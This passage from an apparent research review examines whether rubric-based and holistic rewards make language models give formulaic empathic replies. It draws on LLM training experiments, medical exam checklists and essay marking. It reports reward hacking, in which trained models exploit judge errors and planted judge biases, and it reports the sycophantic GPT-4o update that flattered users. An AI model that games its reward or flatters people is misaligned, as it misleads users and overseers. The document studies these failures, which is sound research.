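There are some reasons to think they might have been. The raters weren't the people who had asked for support, and each of them read only four to eight replies by a mix of writers. The tenth reply with the same structure may be much less comforting than the first. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the "predictable cadence" to become noticeable only after several interactions, and point out that a model that responds the same way to every situation must be ignoring some features of the situation.

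In one of their examples, a user describes fits of rage over a video game that have led to self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo expresses sorrow, says the passion is understandable, and gives six numbered tips with bold headings. The first is to set time limits for gaming, and the last is to seek professional help. The tips are sensible enough for someone who gets too annoyed at games, but self-harm probably calls for a different order.

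On the other hand, a reply can match the template without being generic. Both replies to the bereaved daughter begin as the template does, with sorrow followed by validation. On a plausible coding, only their last sentences keep them from matching. The stock reply ends with an offer of help, and the shorter one ends with a question. Matching the template therefore doesn't distinguish the reply that addresses her estrangement from the one that ignores it. Paraphrasing counts as a single tactic whether it picks out what matters most to the user or merely repeats her words.

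The study also can't show that the models are insensitive to the particular case, because Gueorguieva and colleagues don't judge which tactics were appropriate for which posts. They call their work descriptive.

### Repetition within a conversation

A conversation is a better place to look for insensitivity, because what a person needs usually changes as she talks. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) measured how often supporters reused a tactic from one turn in their next. The probability was between 0.50 and 0.56 in 322 emotional-support conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 or Llama 2, and 0.27 in 50 conversations between people. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, models and people scored almost the same.

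Part of this gap arises because using more tactics per turn makes repetition more likely by chance. The human supporters wrote about 21 words and used about two tactics per turn. If someone picks two of the ten tactics at random each turn, a tactic used in one turn will recur in the next 20% of the time, compared with 50% if they pick five. A model that fits more tactics into longer messages will therefore look more repetitive even if it has no tendency to repeat itself.

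But Zhan and colleagues also measured how often a tactic appears when it was absent from the previous turn. The previous turn made little difference for people but a large difference for models, so models do seem to repeat tactics. Some of this repetition could come from the users, since a person who wants advice in one turn may still want it in the next.

It isn't clear how much users mind the repetition. Users rated their experience after 69 of the conversations, and those whose conversations were more repetitive were less willing to use the system again (a correlation of −0.29). That was the only one of eight correlations to reach the usual threshold for significance, and it would miss that threshold after a correction for multiple tests. The three models are also from the 2023 generation, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

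### Training on a single score for quality

Zhan and colleagues' training experiment comes closer to a real control. They used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. At each turn the model wrote eight candidate replies, and a reward model called PsychoCounsel gave each one overall score. In the quality-only condition, the reward consisted only of that score and penalties for length and for mentioning the tactics by name.

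Two other conditions added a bonus that depended on the tactics. The bonus for change compares the new reply with the supporter's previous turn:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_t(k)\,\log\frac{Q_t(k)}{P_{t-1}(k)}$$

Here $Q_t(k)$ is the share of tactic $k$ in the new reply and $P_{t-1}(k)$ is its share in the previous turn. The team adds a small constant to every count so that no share is zero. Suppose the previous turn had two sentences of validation and two of advice. A new reply with the same mix earns 0, while a reply with two sentences of paraphrasing and two questions earns about 2.4.

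The bonus for breadth looks only at the new reply:

$$H(Q_t) = -\sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_t(k)\,\log Q_t(k)$$

The reward is largest when a reply uses all ten tactics equally. A reply with one sentence for each tactic would receive 2.3, while both replies in the example above would receive about 1.35, whatever came before them.

A language model scored empathy from 1 to 5. In the table, "self-orientation" is how far the reply shifts attention to the supporter, and the chance column is the number of tactics per turn divided by ten.

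| | Words | Tactics per turn | Repetition expected by chance | Repetition observed | Empathy score | Self-orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 21 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 2.90 | 1.48 |
| 1.7B: before training | 70 | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 3.60 | 1.07 |
| 1.7B: quality only | 199 | 6.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 4.42 | 1.08 |
| 1.7B: quality and change | 171 | 5.04 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 4.54 | 1.06 |
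| 1.7B: quality and breadth | 241 | 8.57 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 3.56 | 3.60 |
| 4B: before training | 75 | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 3.75 | 1.08 |
| 4B: quality only | 205 | 6.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 4.62 | 1.05 |
| 4B: quality and change | 170 | 4.67 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 4.67 | 1.15 |
| 4B: quality and breadth | 197 | 8.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 3.49 | 4.23 |

Training on quality alone raised the empathy score a lot and also raised repetition, from 0.51 to 0.65 in the smaller model and from 0.57 to 0.67 in the larger one. If the quality score really is holistic, a model can become more formulaic even when its reward contains no checklist.

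After quality-only training, both models repeated tactics about as often as they would have by choosing at random, given how many they used per turn (see the chance column). The repetition therefore probably came from putting more tactics into every reply, which made overlap between consecutive replies hard to avoid, rather than from a stronger preference for particular tactics. This is still formulaic in a sense, because a supporter who uses nearly every tactic every time isn't choosing what this person needs now.

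A user in one of the test conversations is burning out after a promotion, and ends by admitting that it's hard to open up when she doesn't know what she needs. The human supporter answers, "Okay...let's keep talking and try to figure out what you need." The smaller quality-trained model writes about 180 words. It tells her that her voice matters, that she is taking brave steps and that she is "doing better than you think", and it asks four questions. It mentions her spouse and her boss, but most of the rest could have been written to anyone.

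The human supporters averaged 2.90, lower than the untrained models, so we should be careful with the empathy score. The judge scored six behaviours: validating emotions, encouraging the user to elaborate, showing understanding by paraphrasing, giving unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing emotions. Its scores agreed with expert raters about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But the score is a checklist, and a 12-word reply has little room to earn points on it. The largest gain from quality-only training was in encouraging elaboration, which rose from 1.55 to 4.56 in the smaller model, and asking four questions is an easy way to raise that score.

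Rewarding breadth clearly failed. Both models ended up using more than eight tactics per turn, and their empathy scores fell below their starting levels. Self-orientation rose from about 1.1 to 3.6 in one model and 4.2 in the other. One of the ten tactics is self-disclosure, so rewarding breadth encourages a model to talk about experiences it never had. The most obvious box-ticking in the experiment therefore appeared when the team added a reward for covering a list.

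The bonus for change uses the same list of ten tactics, but rewards the model for using different ones from last time. It worked much better than rewarding the model for using many tactics in one reply, which did harm. With the bonus for change, the larger model repeated itself less than chance would predict and had the highest empathy score of any condition. In the smaller model, repetition only fell back to its level before training.

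Another limitation is that the trained models never continued a conversation from their own earlier replies. At every turn, they were given the original human supporter's earlier replies instead, because the user's next message would make no sense after a different reply. It is therefore unknown whether the larger model would keep varying its tactics in a real conversation.

### Where the quality score came from

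The PsychoCounsel reward model, from *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025), learned from preferences derived from scores on seven written principles, rather than from holistic judgments of which reply was better. Zhang and colleagues collected about 26,000 messages from people seeking counselling. For each message, four language models, drawn from a pool of 20, wrote a reply. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle, and the team averaged the seven scores. If two replies' averages differed by at least one point, the higher-scoring one became the "preferred" reply. The reward model was trained on about 34,000 such pairs.

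The principles cover empathy, relevance to the client's situation, clarity, avoiding harm, encouraging self-exploration, supporting autonomy and sensitivity to the client's readiness to change. Averaging the scores for these principles is equivalent to using a rubric with seven equally weighted items. The policy's reward was a single number, but the reward model had learned to produce that number by imitating that rubric, so the reward still depended indirectly on a checklist.

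This makes the experiment a poor control for the claim that itemizing causes stock replies. Someone who thinks thick value concepts resist decomposition can attribute the stock replies to the averaging of the seven scores. The experiment does show, more narrowly, that a model can become more formulaic when nobody checks its replies item by item during training.

It is also a problem for one version of the faulty-rubric reading. The bereavement rubric's obvious defect was having no item about the user's own situation. The seven principles include such an item, which calls for replies "tailored to the client's unique situation", yet the trained model still told a burnt-out employee that her journey was valid. A missing item can't explain that reply. The reward model may not have learned the item properly, or high scores on other items may have offset a low score on this one in the average.

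### Length and flattery

Because reward models tend to score long answers higher, Zhan and colleagues reduced the reward for any reply of more than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The quality-only models' average reply grew from about 70 words to about 200 anyway. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, 200 words is about 260 tokens, so training favoured these longer replies even though the penalty took nearly a quarter of the average reply's reward.

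Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own trained models. They had GPT-4o compare these models' replies with its own, using the seven principles. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, won 87% of the comparisons without a length limit and 77% when replies had to be similar in length. A smaller model's win rate fell from 69% to 46%. Length therefore explained part of the advantage, but not all of it for the larger model. Two professional therapists also preferred the larger model's replies overall, but found them less clear than GPT-4o's when length was unlimited.

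Flattery has caused more trouble in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

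The update added a new reward based on whether users gave a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. This reward is very unlike a checklist, because users press one button and give no reasons. OpenAI thinks it probably contributed to the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but still considers the signal useful. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

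The episode is a cleaner control than the PsychoCounsel experiment in that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weren't based on a list of principles. It is a worse control in that the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. The company also trains on other rewards, including some for correctness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec. It believes the changes weakened a "primary reward signal" that had been holding sycophancy in check, but it didn't explain what that signal was. If the signal included explicit criteria, those criteria had been limiting the sycophancy that the holistic reward encouraged.

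Sycophancy also differs somewhat from a stock reply, because an agreeable model says different things to people with different opinions. But it gives the same kind of support whether or not the opinion deserves it, so it still fails to respond to the particular case. The episode is therefore decent evidence for the optimization reading, and it fits the experiments on overoptimized reward models.

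OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers, who check new models by talking to them, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

A missing item on the list explains the failure about as well as a quality that no list could contain. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it set about adding one. Experienced testers did sense something that the measurements hadn't shown, and someone who thinks such qualities can't be itemized will see this as support. But the testers hadn't identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The episode also weakens the argument that a template must be empathetic because people like it, since the users in the trial had liked the sycophantic model.

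### Whether raters have a checklist in mind

A critic can object that holistic rewards always contain hidden checklists. Someone who gives a comforting message a quick overall rating may only be checking for the usual signs, such as an apology, a named feeling and an invitation to talk. If so, training on her preferences rewards the model for following an unwritten list, and people who blame itemizing for stock replies would expect them under holistic rewards too.

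There is some evidence that overall judgements and averaged checklists give similar results. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B which of two counselling replies was better, without giving it the seven principles, it agreed with the checklist's labels 88% of the time. Two therapists who had the principles agreed with the labels, on average, in 88.5% of the pairs they checked.

But agreement about the result doesn't show that the judges used the same method. The pairs were also easy, because the team kept only replies that differed by at least a full point. Someone who ranks runners by eye will agree with someone using a stopwatch about most races that aren't close. And two of the general-purpose reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested agreed with the labels only 58% and 69% of the time, so not every overall score is equivalent to the same list.

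The objection is also awkward for the people most likely to make it, who hold that empathy resists decomposition. If raters' judgements of empathy follow a short list, someone could write the list down, and empathy as those raters perceive it would be decomposable. To avoid this conclusion, the critic has to say that the list is a lazy shortcut and that careful judges recognize real empathy in some other way. Strangers who rate a handful of messages for a few minutes may well use such a shortcut, but it is less plausible that a bereaved person would use one to judge replies to her own message. If the critic is right about careful judges, holistic rewards would work with better raters, which developers can try.

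Pairs like the two replies to the bereaved daughter would make a good test, since the worse reply has more of the usual signs of empathy. If people given no checklist prefer the stock reply, they are probably relying on those signs, and their preferences can't serve as a control. If they prefer the shorter reply but a reward model trained on their choices prefers the stock one, the reward model has failed to learn their preference. If the reward model ranks such pairs correctly at first but a policy trained against it drifts into stock replies, optimization is probably the cause.

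## People scored by checklist: empathy in medical exams and rubrics for writing

Medical students know roughly what empathy is before they start training. If a student tells a patient "I'm sorry to hear that" only to get a mark from an examiner, it can't be because they don't understand empathy. Exams for people therefore help to show whether people tick boxes only when they don't understand a concept.

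### Marks for saying the right words

In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move through a series of stations, and every candidate gets the same task at a given station. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* describes a typical exam as having around ten stations, often lasting 5 to 10 minutes each. At many stations, an actor plays the patient. The examiner can mark with an itemized checklist, which gives credit for particular actions, or with a global rating, which is a judgement of the whole performance or a broad aspect of it.

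Empathy can be a checklist item in medical exams. Atkins and Roberts (2018), in *Assessing institutional empathy in medical settings*, quote the writer Leslie Jamison, who worked as a medical actor. Item 31 on her checklist was "Voiced empathy for my situation/problem". Jamison grew used to hearing "that must be really hard" from student after student, whether she was playing a mother with a dying baby or a woman afraid of having a seizure in a grocery store.

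In *'I'm sorry to hear that'*, Laughey, Brown and Finn (2020) interviewed 19 students training as physician associates at two UK medical schools. The students disliked having to express sympathy they didn't feel, especially in OSCEs (practical clinical exams). The researchers call this discomfort "empathic dissonance". One student said that the phrase "I'm sorry to hear that" sounds false in an exam "because you have to tick the box", and that with a real patient they wouldn't just pass a comment and move on. Another was criticised after a practice exam for showing no empathy in a situation where they wouldn't have shown any in real life.

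These students had a much richer idea of empathy than the one in item 31. They mentioned listening, matching the patient's tone, getting down to the level of a patient in bed and taking time over a treatment plan. So an incentive can be enough to make people who have the concept tick boxes, if the marking accepts stock phrases.

The undecomposability reading is consistent with this, because it locates the fault in the list rather than the learner. But stock replies alone don't show that a student has failed to learn what empathy is. The faulty-rubric reading fits the students' accounts well, since an item that gives credit for voicing empathy does so regardless of whether the words suit the patient. Laughey and colleagues doubt that OSCEs should assess empathy at all, but suggest that schools that do assess it could limit this to a few stations, such as those on breaking bad news. The optimization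 reading has less support, because it predicts that performance will be good at first and then get worse, whereas a student can read the marking criteria and prepare the phrase before the first exam.

Interviews are limited evidence of what students do, because students may overestimate how well they treat real patients, and nobody in this study checked. In *How Do Medical Students Respond to Emotional Cues and Concerns*, Zhou, Collinson and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings of 40 OSCE consultations. Students responded differently to different types of emotional cue, so they weren't simply repeating one routine.

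Another student, quoted in *Empathy in Medical Education*, describes the same pressure, saying that in an OSCE "you drop in a statement" about how hard it must be. *Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?*, a review of interview studies, found that formal teaching mostly helped students empathize but that the tick-box approach to exams did harm. The review quotes the same student to illustrate the harm, so the two sources are not independent on this point.

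The habit can also spread beyond the exam. In *Being kind in unkind spaces*, a first-year student recalls a friend failing to get a breakfast sandwich from a delivery app. The student told the friend he was really sorry about what had happened, then wondered why he had used his "doctor voice".

Formulaic empathy has causes besides exam marks. The students in Laughey and colleagues' study had watched qualified doctors say "I feel so sorry" and go straight to the next question. The students blamed a lack of time and a wish to avoid emotional strain. Removing the empathy item from the exam checklist would not change either.

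### Examiners who judge empathy for themselves

The UK licensing exam that Atkins and Roberts studied grades candidates on broad domains, including interpersonal skills. Candidates used stock phrases there too, and successful candidates used them more often than unsuccessful ones. But examiners who watched video clips often complained that candidates sounded formulaic or insincere.

Atkins and Roberts found that successful candidates adapted the phrases. One candidate's patient wanted a drug that the National Health Service doesn't ordinarily provide. She told him, "do you know what i really do understand that", and added that it must be particularly frustrating if his friends had been allowed to have it. She got full marks in every domain. Atkins and Roberts think that adding "do you know what" and "really" made a standard phrase sound less rehearsed and more sincere, and that explaining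 why she understood his frustration also helped.

Another candidate, of South Asian origin, spoke to a mother who was worried about how her partner's brother behaved towards her son. He told her he could see why she was concerned and that it was not something to take lightly. He got 1 mark out of 3 for interpersonal skills, and the examiners ticked a comment that he did not appear to develop rapport or show sensitivity. Atkins and Roberts point to his low, even pitch, which can sound uncaring to British listeners but conventionally conveys respect or bad news in English influenced by North Indian languages.

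The two candidates faced very different scenarios, so comparing them can't show how much the intonation lowered the marks. But the comparison does give a reason to be careful with the verdict "formulaic", which may partly reflect accent when examiners share a way of speaking with some candidates and not others. Examiners also can't ask the patient whether the empathy helped, because the patient is an actor who isn't really in distress.

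Stock phrases aren't always unwelcome either. The actors interviewed for *Medical communication* valued effective empathic statements, although they disliked "robotic" tick-list questions. In 2019, Harada, Hirayama and colleagues wrote in *Assessing the empathy of medical students during medical interview training in Japan* that nobody had yet analysed whether the methods for evaluating empathy in OSCEs were valid. The better comparisons of checklists and global ratings mostly concern skills other than empathy.

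### Whether checklists miss expertise

If a checklist leaves out part of what makes a doctor good, expert examiners should notice differences between doctors that the checklist doesn't record. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested this with 53 general surgery residents with one to six years of postgraduate training. The residents performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations. Two surgeons marked each station. One completed a checklist for the task and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

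The global ratings were more consistent from station to station than the checklist scores. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of that consistency, was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the global rating that followed it and 0.85 for the global rating alone. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in how long residents had trained. Adding the global rating from the same surgeon raised this to 71%. Filling in a checklist first did not make the global rating more reliable or valid.

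A smaller study from 1997, *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents*, also found that global ratings distinguished between levels of training and checklists did not. But it had only 20 residents, so the checklists could easily have missed a real difference. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, made the same criticism of checklists in psychiatric diagnosis. One likely explanation is that experienced doctors need fewer questions to reach a diagnosis, so they score lower on a checklist that gives a mark for each question.

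Later evidence is kinder to checklists. A systematic review of simulation-based exams, with searches up to February 2013, found 45 studies that used both methods. It pooled their reliability figures, where 1 would mean perfect consistency:

| Consistency | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

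Examiners agreed with one another about equally well whether they used checklists or global forms. Scores from the two methods were also usually related to other measures, such as level of training, to a similar degree. Items on the global forms were highly consistent with one another, but this is not clearly an advantage, because an examiner with a good overall impression may mark every item up.

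The average correlation between checklist scores and global ratings in the review was 0.76. If separate examiners had completed the two forms, examiner error alone would limit the correlation to about $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.78} \approx 0.79$, which would explain almost all of the difference between 0.76 and a perfect correlation. But when the same examiner completes both forms, as one of the surgeons did in Regehr and colleagues' study, that examiner's errors affect both scores and inflate the correlation.

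A more recent exam for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training gave a similar result. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 of the 27 stations. The ratings rose while the checklist scores did not at only one station.

The quality of the checklist and of the examiners' training seems to matter a great deal. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, examiners agreed poorly about whether residents had done things correctly and on time, with coefficients of 0.30 and 0.39. In *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, which used simulated emergencies with children, agreement was above 0.9 for both the checklist and the global ratings. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* reports that doctors often disagree about what a checklist should include and how much each item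 should count. These findings favour the faulty-rubric reading.

Even the early gap is weak evidence about value concepts, because it appeared in surgical technique. Calling someone's suturing skilled is evaluative in a sense, since it means they suture well, but it is very different from judging whether someone is kind. If checklists miss part of what surgeons can see when they watch a colleague operate, the cause may be the complexity of expert performance.

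### Sadler's case against preset criteria

University teachers face the same choice when they mark essays. In analytic grading, they judge the work separately on each criterion in a preset list and combine the results, usually by a formula. In holistic grading, they judge the work as a whole and give their reasons afterwards. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that the two methods would give many works different grades even if markers made no mistakes. He blames analytic grading for the difference.

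Sadler's first reason is that any usable list is a small sample of the possible criteria. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12, but a collection he drew on contained more than 50 and was still not exhaustive. He also thinks that markers know some criteria only from experience and may be unable, even in principle, to put them into words. Criteria also interact, as holists about reasons would expect. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a combination may matter more or less than its criteria do separately. Sadler doubts that a longer list would help, because the more finely a marker divides the work, the harder it is to recover how its parts worked together.

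Much of his evidence comes from conversations with academics, who describe some essays that are brilliant overall without being outstanding on every criterion, and others that do well on every criterion but are mediocre overall. Some markers resolve the conflict by adjusting the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they think the essay deserves, which makes the analytic grade a holistic one in practice. If clinical examiners do the same, checklists will seem to match expert judgement more closely than they do.

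Not all of these conflicts support the view that thick concepts resist decomposition. Sadler reports that a marker can sometimes name a crucial criterion that was missing from the list. The marker can then add it for next year's students, so the list was just incomplete. In other cases, the marker sees a quality that she can't define. These cases fit the view better, although failing to find the words while marking a pile of essays doesn't prove that the quality can't be defined. It would be useful to know how often each kind of case occurs, and whether colleagues could name what the marker couldn't.

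Holistic marking has its own problems, which Sadler says researchers have documented since the 1920s. A mediocre essay gets a lower mark if it follows several excellent ones. Markers let their knowledge of a student's personality or diligence affect the grade, and they become more lenient or more severe as they work through a pile. Cyril Burt seems to have been the first to propose marking by criteria, in 1920, and the early work mainly aimed to make markers more consistent. Most later comparisons of the two methods have also focused on consistency, which doesn't settle which method gives the truer grade. Bloxham, in *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education*, adds that explicit standards still need individual interpretation. If length or an impressive vocabulary sways a tired marker, students could also game a holistic mark by supplying either without having anything to say.

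Sadler concedes that people can check a holistic judgement only against other judgements. So when a checklist score differs from an expert's judgement, the difference counts against the checklist only if there is some reason to trust the expert. Agreement among several experts who mark independently would be such a reason, as long as they don't all share the same bias.

He also proposes a strict test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. The list fails if anyone can find or create an outstanding work that doesn't excel on all the criteria, or a work that is strong on all of them but isn't of high quality. The bereavement rubric fails in both ways, because the shorter reply is good but misses two items, and the stock reply has every item but isn't good.

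A list that is merely too strict unfairly undervalues some students' outstanding work, but it doesn't reward box-ticking. Sadler observes that people seem to talk more often about things that are "more than the sum of their parts" than about things that are less. If teachers' complaints follow the same pattern, many are about lists that are too strict, and so have little to do with box-ticking.

Researchers could separate the effect of the incentive from the limits of the list by marking essays from students who had never seen the criteria. If empty, high-scoring essays were common among these students too, the incentive couldn't explain them. The markers could then add every missing criterion they could name and mark a fresh set of essays. If, after several rounds of this, high scores still went to essays that independent experts agreed were poor, that would be much better evidence that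 the quality resists itemizing than even a large number of students saying "I'm sorry to hear that".

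## Judge errors and missing penalties in written rubrics

A rubric score can be too high because the judge passes criteria that the reply doesn't meet, or because the rubric has no penalty for something that makes replies worse. A developer can replace an inaccurate judge without changing the rubric. A missing penalty is closer to what Sadler complained about in essay marking, and it's harder to say whether better drafting would fix it. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish the two faults.

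### One training judge and a panel of three

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on medical questions and separately on science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the medical rubrics they analysed averaged about 26 criteria. They ran the training twice in each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. They then compared both judges with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in training. On the model's answers before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

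Mahmoud and colleagues looked for judge errors by having the training judge and the panel apply the same rubric to the same answers. If the judge and the panel disagree, the rubric can't be the reason. To find faults in the rubric, the researchers had the panel's models compare the trained and untrained models' answers, once with the rubric and once without it. If the panel picks the trained model's answers only when using the rubric, judge errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

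### The exploitation rate

The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejects, weighted by importance:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in N_t} w_c}$$

Here $N_t$ is the set of criteria that the training judge passes at checkpoint $t$ but didn't pass at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. $R_t$ is the subset of $N_t$ that all three panel members reject, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. If the judge newly passes three criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 0.7, the exploitation rate is 0.7/2.0, or 35%.

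With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions under the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the model makes no more use of the judge's mistakes than before. If the judge wrongly passes 39 criteria in every period while the number of deserved new passes falls from 61 to 21, the rate goes from 39% to 65%. Something like this probably explains part of the rise, because real improvements get harder to find. But Mahmoud and colleagues also describe training as producing more errors of the same kinds, and performance fell on an outside test, HealthBench. The model trained under the weak judge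 peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained under the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

The optimization reading predicts this kind of rise and fall. But both runs used the same rubrics and training settings, so the amount of training can't explain why only one declined. At least over 450 steps, the difference was due to the judge.

The panel is also made up of language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't assume its verdicts are correct. They compared all the judges with medical experts' pass and fail labels, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure on which 100 is perfect. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did about as well, at 80.2, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3. When the panel rejects a criterion that the strong judge passed, it isn't obvious which is wrong,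 so the 15% to 21% may include many of the panel's own mistakes. The rise under the weak judge is more convincing, because a panel that was equally harsh throughout wouldn't produce it.

### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 53,447 undeserved passes by the reason for the mistake, and it found three main kinds. The table shows how each would look in an empathy rubric, using invented criteria added to the rubric for the bereaved daughter. The last column explains how a careless judge could pass the stock reply.

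| Mistake | Share | Added criterion (illustration) | How the stock reply could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a criterion that is only partly met | 36.0% | Acknowledges both the death and the estrangement | It acknowledges the death |
| Treating something unstated as if the reply had stated it | 34.6% | Tells her that one memory is enough for the eulogy | "There is no right way to grieve" seems to imply it |
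| Matching the topic or a related idea instead of the precise point | 29.4% | Recognizes why giving this eulogy is hard for her | It mentions that losing a parent is hard |

The shorter reply meets all three criteria, so these criteria improve the list. But a judge that made all three mistakes would again give the stock reply full marks, and a researcher who looked only at the scores might conclude that specific criteria don't help.

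None of these mistakes has much to do with value. A judge can overlook half of a compound criterion about plasma volume as easily as half of one about grief. The proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same in both subjects and under both judges, although the weak judge made far more mistakes.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) reports a more blatant version, called vacuous credit. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ by region, but the judge still gives it credit.

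To see how common this is, they took 1,000 responses that had passed a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic statements, the judges passed 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Some responses may have lacked the required content from the start, leaving nothing to delete, so the test probably overstates how often these judges miss a real deletion. Even so, when a judge passes most responses after the required content is deleted, training gives a model little reward for including it.

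Frontier judges also make mistakes. According to *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), they sometimes accept partial evidence and sometimes impose requirements that the rubric doesn't contain. The mistakes of three such judges overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If some criteria were impossible to judge, we would expect different judges to fail on the same ones. The low overlap suggests that the mistakes come more from the individual judges than from the criteria. This supports the faulty-rubric reading, although nobody has repeated the comparison on criteria about empathy.

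However, a single judge can be very consistent. In tests for *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave matching verdicts on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. A judge that stable probably makes systematic mistakes, which are easier to exploit than random ones.

### Biases planted on purpose

Real judges have many biases at once, so it's hard to show that any one of them caused a model's behaviour. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, an environment that gets around this by adding a known bias to a judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores the answer against the rubric, and a second copy checks for a particular feature. If the feature is present, the reward rises by 0.5:

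$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The planted biases favoured particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer by its own author, and a particular format. Each was tested on medical questions and on a set of instruction-following tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter model in training.

Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. It began as early as step 68, for blessing phrases on the medical questions, and as late as step 478, for self-praise on the instruction-following tasks. The model tended to find a bias sooner if the favoured feature already accompanied good answers early in training. On the medical questions, blessing phrases were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise was clearly more common in bad answers, and the model did not start exploiting it until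 step 460.

This is a problem for empathy rubrics, because condolences and named feelings probably accompany good replies to people in distress. A judge that overvalues them would reward something the model already tends to do when it replies well, so the model should quickly learn to exploit the error. That prediction rests on only six cases and one small model, and nobody has tested it on emotional support.

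Training with the unbiased judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a planted bias towards blessing phrases, it reached only 43.2, and with one towards self-praise, it fell to 36.1. Since the criteria stayed the same, this is causal evidence that a biased judge can spoil training even when the criteria have no faults.

### What the rubric never penalized

The strong judge didn't solve the problem. When the panel's models used the rubric to compare the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained one, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

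| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A better judge still removed a little over half of the quality loss in medicine and about four fifths of it in science. Under the weak judge, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. Under the strong judge, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. These figures come from one training run per setting, so chance could have affected them.

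Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rest of the loss comes from the rubrics' criteria. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something made up 8.6%, and the remainder fit neither group. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

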